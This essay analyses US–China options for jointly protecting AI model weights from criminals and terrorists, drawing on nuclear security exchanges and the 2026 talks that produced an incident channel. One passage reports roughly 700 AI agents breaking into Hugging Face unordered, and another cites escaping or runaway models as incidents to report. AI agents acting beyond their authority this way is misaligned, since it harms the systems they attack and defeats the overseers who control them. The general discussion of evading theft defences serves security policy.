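Nuclear material accounting works poorly as a model for protecting AI model weights. A careful inventory will eventually show that a kilogram of uranium is missing, but copying the weights leaves the original file unchanged. The laboratory can search its logs for signs of copying, but a skilled intruder may have altered them. The police could also return the uranium Smirnov took to his institute, which they can't do with a copied file.

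Ownership also differs between the nuclear and AI cases. Russian and Chinese nuclear sites belonged to the state, and the American weapons laboratories worked for the US government, so officials could decide what to exchange. Anthropic and Alibaba are private companies with competitors, customers and shareholders. Their governments could sign an agreement, but the companies would have to carry it out, and an American company might first need an export licence. It is also hard to imagine Congress paying to improve Alibaba's security the way it paid for fences at Russian nuclear sites.

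The most serious difference is that the rival wants to steal the weights. The United States had about 100 tonnes of its own plutonium, so a Russian official could show an American engineer a fence without suspecting him of planning a theft. Chinese intelligence has an obvious use for the weights of Mythos. A state's hackers must avoid the same alarms that catch criminal gangs on a laboratory's network. They can study and attack those alarms from another continent, whereas a thief has to go to a nuclear store in person, however much he knows about it.

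Joint testing at a mock facility might work better for AI than it did for uranium. Engineers from both countries could build a secure enclave for model weights at a neutral site and put an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 inside it. They could then test a cap on outgoing data or a tamper-resistant device by trying to steal the weights. Nobody would have to reveal a real laboratory's layout, and a successful theft would do no harm because the weights are already public. Both sides would presumably hold back their best attacks, so the enclave might pass the test and still fail against a real intelligence service. The test could at least show whether the enclave would stop ordinary criminals.

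### Supporters and critics of the comparison

Bucknall and colleagues use permissive action links as a precedent for sharing AI safety techniques that lower everybody's risk without exposing commercial or military secrets. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states should keep AI chips and model weights from terrorists much as they do fissile material, and that the United States and China share an interest in doing so. That is a good argument for each country to guard its own weights, but it doesn't follow that either should explain to the other how it does so.

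Hui Zhang, a physicist who studies China's nuclear policy, proposed in 2014 that the United States and China restart laboratory exchanges gradually, beginning with less sensitive work that both found beneficial, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). AI laboratories could likewise begin with shared standards and a mock enclave. But the Cox Report ended an exchange that was closely supervised and confined to modest topics, so limiting a programme to less sensitive topics does not protect it from a spying scandal elsewhere.

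Some critics think American laboratories have already shared too much with China. Hecker cites a recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, which accuses the Department of Energy of letting China exploit publicly funded research through collaborations. He finds the report alarmingly similar to the Cox Report and argues that it overlooks how advanced China already is.

Others doubt that AI can be controlled like nuclear material. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments can't enforce limits on who has powerful models, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of building a given capability keeps falling. They would rather make society better able to withstand misuse. The spread of Chinese open-weight models supports their argument, but those models are still a few months behind the best ones, so the best weights are still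 worth guarding.

Hecker's own account suggests that an exchange can pass on valuable knowledge without revealing secrets. He thinks the Chinese scientists who visited Los Alamos were less interested in particular secrets than in how Americans organised research, trained people and connected experiments to computer models. He is proud of the cooperation and believes China would have built a strong weapons programme without it, but by his account knowledge of these methods lasts much longer than a stolen fact. Similarly, a Chinese engineer could spend a month with an American security team without seeing a single alarm threshold and still learn how the team decides which alarms to ignore.

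## The 2026 US–China talks on keeping AI models from non-state actors

American and Chinese nuclear scientists were able to work together because both governments came to fear the same thieves. In May 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a similar reason for official talks about AI. He wanted the two countries to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, meaning criminals, terrorists and anyone else not directed by a government. By early December the two governments had promised to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but had announced no joint plan to protect model weights.

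### From Beijing to Shenzhen

President Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" for AI, particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. A few days later Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed that the presidents had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. His reported remarks mentioned AI serving human progress but not non-state actors.

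By September the Americans wanted to discuss much more. A source quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* said that Washington had suggested asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The same source said that Washington feared a future Chinese model as capable as Mythos, and planned to accuse Chinese laboratories of copying American models through distillation.

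Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, as Lim and Kok report. On 24 September, the spokesman for China's commerce ministry said only that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI, as part of their trade consultations, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai (2026).

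The two governments reached a formal agreement during Xi's state visit to Washington that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical statements, in which they announce a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said the leaders had agreed on it, but the Chinese government still wrote "AI". The quoted passages don't mention non-state actors or stolen models.

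Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, in a speech at a dinner in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke at the dinner. 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) that he called for cooperation in trade, technology and culture, and for careful handling of differences.

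On 19 November, Trump and Xi met again, for about an hour, in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should communicate better to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. Xi's published remark only partly supports Bessent's account, because it was about AI in general.

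It is unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place. The White House had promised the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese government "in November". The Shenzhen meeting apparently wasn't that round, since five days later a caption in Gilad Abiri's (2026) article in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the round as due that month. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that both sides had confirmed a round for 27 November. No other outlet seems to have given that date, and by 3 December there was no public sign that the meeting had happened. The two sides may have met without publicity or postponed the round, perhaps until after the presidents' next meeting, expected in Miami in December.

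### What counts as an incident

The two governments have not said publicly what they would report through the new channel. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI, or a market crash. He also asked who would be at each end of the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has explained what happens after an alert.

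Chinese negotiators seem to have had the same questions. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), cites one person involved as saying that time was short in September and the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November. It suggests that they first agree on what makes a risk serious, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what to do if one side fails to report. Its examples are models that escape or get out of control, and it doesn't mention theft.

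Runaway models are a good topic to start with. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the model hub Hugging Face, though no one at OpenAI had ordered it. If such agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think the United States was attacking it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that it was unclear how either government could reassure the other. A channel between them would help, because an American official could say that the intrusion was an accident and name the computers the agents were using, without describing any laboratory's defences.

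Experts outside government could draft the missing definitions. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Tsinghua University centre where Sun Chenghao works have held Track II talks on AI and national security since 2019. The talks initially focused on military AI, and the two institutions also worked on a shared glossary of AI terms. The same approach would suit theft by non-state actors, because experts could agree on a definition of "stolen model" without discussing how anyone protects their models.

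### Sorting defences by attacker

Bessent's original aim suggests a simple rule of sharing security knowledge that stops criminals and terrorists and withholding knowledge that stops states. RAND's grades of attacker provide a way to test this rule.

| Attacker | Examples of defences | What a rival would gain | What the sharer would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amateurs and ordinary criminals** | Encrypted weights, prompt software updates, a log of who opens the file | Little, because anyone can download the advice | Little |
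| **Organised gangs, terrorist groups, disloyal employees** | Spotting unusual copying, rehearsing the response to a break-in | Possibly a lot, because these take experience | Depends on how the sharer describes them |
| **State intelligence services** | The setting of the cap on outgoing data, the search for foreign agents among staff | A great deal | How the rival's own spies could get in |

The rule works at the top and bottom of the table. At the top, a Chinese laboratory that still keeps weights on laptops doesn't need American advice to stop, because it can read RAND's report for free. It may need money or stricter management. At the bottom, an American laboratory would be explaining its best protection to the intelligence service most likely to try to defeat it.

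Some security advice is harder to share with a rival state because criminals and spies often use the same routes to steal models. Criminals may be able to use up to 30 of the 38 attack vectors RAND lists, and states can use those too. An employee who sells a password to a gang could also sell it to an intelligence service, so advice on catching that employee also helps the service avoid mistakes that would get the employee caught.

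### Six things the two sides might share

The form of an exchange therefore matters more than its subject. Six kinds of knowledge fall into the middle group:

| | Benefit | Exposure | Safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident notices** | Police can seize a gang's servers, and other laboratories can block them | How and when the victim noticed | Facts about the gang only, sent after the victim has closed the gap |
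| **Training** | Staff learn how to investigate a break-in | Instructors reveal their own laboratory's habits, and spies get to know them | Courses based on old public cases, taught by people who don't guard any weights |
| **Generic tools** | Both sides can detect poisoned packages and model files | Attackers can practise against the tool, and a partner could hide a backdoor in it | Public code that each side inspects and builds for itself |
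| **Insider-theft practice** | Laboratories catch dishonest employees sooner | A foreign service learns how to coach a recruit | Closed cases and general rules, without the warning signs that staff look for |
| **Tests on mock systems** | Both sides learn whether a design would stop a gang | Each side sees some of the other's attack methods | Shop-bought equipment, published weights and attack tools that criminals already have |
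| **Checks by a neutral party** | Each side learns that the other's weights aren't easy to steal | The inspector sees the layout and the gaps | A pass on a fixed list of basic measures, with no notes leaving the building |

Generic tools are the easiest to share, because engineers in both countries already write and repair open-source software together. Training from public cases is nearly as safe, and it could teach more than a written standard, since people have to practise deciding which of a hundred alarms to investigate first. The mock enclave inspired by the nuclear demonstrations is also safe to share, provided nobody uses a secret method to attack it.

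Incident notices are harder to judge. Warning about a failed theft is fairly safe, but reporting a successful one is riskier for the victim. Suppose a gang copies an American laboratory's weights and stores them on a rented server in Guangzhou. If someone told Chinese police where the server was, they could seize it within hours. But Chinese intelligence could copy the weights before the police deleted them, and the laboratory would never know.

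A stolen model is probably the incident that most deserves a warning and that its victim would least like to report. The laboratory would have more reason to report it if the gang that stole the model were about to publish the weights, because Chinese intelligence would then get them anyway. The laboratory could also ask the FBI to try to get the hosting company to disconnect the server holding the weights, without explaining what was on it. That might fail, but it would avoid telling a rival state where to find the file.

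Laboratories might have to hold back much of what they have learned about insider theft. Any laboratory can learn from the public indictment of Linwei Ding that somebody has to read the logs, but not which patterns in them deserve attention. An honest Chinese security manager would want to know those patterns, but so would an intelligence officer preparing a recruit inside Google. American laboratories can safely recommend that two people approve every copy of the weights, but they should keep the list of suspicious patterns to themselves.

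A neutral check has a different weakness, which is that a foreign intelligence service could learn from a certificate of the laboratory's exact security level what it must beat. A certificate that the laboratory has *at least* the measures needed against criminals reveals much less, because a laboratory with far stronger protection would get the same one. A laboratory that kept failing the check would still attract attention because it had no certificate. The two countries would also have to agree on an inspector, and each would worry that the other had recruited that person.

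### An invented cost-benefit example

Even a safer form may reveal something, so a laboratory or an official has to weigh the benefit against the added risk. All the numbers in this example are invented. An American official is deciding whether a laboratory may teach a Chinese one a practice that makes theft by criminals less likely:

- Without the practice, criminals have a 4 per cent chance each year of stealing the Chinese laboratory's weights. With it, the chance is 2 per cent. Such a theft would do 100 units of harm to the United States.
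- Without the exchange, the Chinese state has a 10 per cent chance each year of stealing the American laboratory's weights. With it, the chance is 11 per cent, because Chinese intelligence learns something about the laboratory's defences. That theft would do 300 units of harm.

The expected gain is the fall in the first chance times the harm, 0.02 × 100 = 2. The expected loss is the rise in the second chance times its harm, 0.01 × 300 = 3. The loss is larger, so the official should refuse. If the laboratory could teach the practice without revealing anything, the loss would be zero and the official should agree.

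The starting chances of 4 and 10 per cent don't affect the result by themselves. What counts is how much each chance changes and how harmful each theft would be. If the other three estimates stay the same, any one of these changes would make the gain equal the loss:

| Estimate | In the example | Gain equals loss at |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of criminal theft | 2 percentage points | 3 points |
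| Harm from criminal theft | 100 | 150 |
| Rise in the chance of state theft | 1 percentage point | about 0.67 points |
| Harm from state theft | 300 | 200 |

The decision depends on a difference of a third of a percentage point in the risk of state theft, which nobody can measure. A laboratory with a constant annual risk of 10 per cent has about a 35 per cent chance of going ten years without a theft, compared with about 31 per cent if the annual risk is 11 per cent. Ten years without a detected theft would therefore hardly help an official tell the two risks apart, and a skilled state service might have stolen the weights without anyone noticing. Looking for forms of sharing that add almost no exposure makes more sense than arguing about whether the added risk is 0.5 points or one.

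The harm from criminal theft is also easy to overestimate. If the Chinese laboratory is going to publish its weights next month, a gang that fails to steal them only has to wait. If the gang can steal a similar model from a third laboratory, protecting the Chinese one achieves little. The gain falls from 2 to 1 if half of the thefts that the practice prevents would happen elsewhere and do the same harm.

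Advice from the Chinese laboratory in return could offset the loss. If that advice cut the American laboratory's risk of criminal theft by one percentage point, and that theft would also do 100 units of harm, the total gain would rise from 2 to 3 and equal the loss. But the Chinese advice would have to be as good as promised, and the official may not find out whether it is until after the American laboratory has given its own.

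### Criminals with better tools

AI is likely to change these numbers because it gives criminals some of the skills of a state service. Anyone can download Kimi K3, which has already completed a simulated attack on a company network. A gang with a better downloadable model might break into a laboratory that would have kept it out a year earlier.

This would give rivals more reason to cooperate. Suppose, in the example, criminals' chance of stealing the Chinese weights rises from 4 to 12 per cent, and the same practice still halves it. The gain becomes 0.06 × 100 = 6, twice the loss, so the official should now agree to share.

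But the practice may now work less well, because it was designed to stop weaker criminals. If it only cut the chance from 12 to 11 per cent, the gain would be 1. Halving the chance would bring a gain of 6, but might require a defence designed to stop states. If explaining that defence raised the risk of state theft by three percentage points, the loss would be 0.03 × 300 = 9, which is more than the gain. Better tools for criminals could therefore make both sides want to share more while reducing what they can safely share.

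How much the US and China gain from discussing defences depends on the kind of attack. AI helps attackers most with finding flaws and breaking into networks. It doesn't give a gang a trusted employee inside a chip factory, or the staff and money of a state. For some time, defences against tampered chips will probably matter only against states, so the two countries gain little by discussing them.

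The US and China will probably come to need defences against network attacks by gangs as well as states, and they can safely discuss some of these defences. The best example is repairs to software that both countries use, since these stop both kinds of attacker. A repair has to arrive before attackers can use the flaw, which gives the two countries' engineers more reason to report flaws quickly.

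Better tools also make gangs harder to distinguish from states. A laboratory that detects a skilled break-in today may reasonably suspect a state, but it will have less reason to if gangs become equally skilled. Some criminals also work for states, so a warning to Beijing about an unknown gang could turn out to be about Beijing's own hackers.

### Supporters and sceptics

Sun Chenghao thinks the incident channel could become the first US–China mechanism designed specifically for AI crises. He told Lim and Kok that named contacts, agreed types of incident and emergency procedures would help the two sides establish facts and intentions early. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, expects the substance to come only after the two sides build some trust, but sees room for cooperation on common interests.

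Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks the two governments could easily set up a notification system but doubts that they would use it effectively. Past experience supports his doubt. In 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that a grand bargain, or anything like an arms control treaty for AI, was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

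Harjani also points out that the plan leaves out the private sector. This matters more for theft than for most other incidents, because the laboratories own the weights and will usually be the first to notice a break-in. Bessent and He Lifeng can agree on a hotline, but if Anthropic's weights were stolen, the company would have to decide whether to tell the US government, which might then tell Beijing. Laboratories could avoid that step by sharing information directly, as suggested in September, but American companies might need an export licence to warn Z.ai.

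Accusations of theft also continue. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry protested on 1 December against American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged trade-secret theft. An espionage accusation ended the nuclear laboratory exchanges in 1999, but the AI talks have so far survived similar accusations. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen despite a new allegation of Chinese spying involving the chip maker Nvidia. Beijing calls the allegation groundless.

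The sceptics are probably right that the channel won't carry anything valuable soon, but the two governments needn't drop it, because they could test it at almost no risk. An American official could warn Beijing about a poisoned software package as soon as the package registry had removed it, and see how long a reply took.
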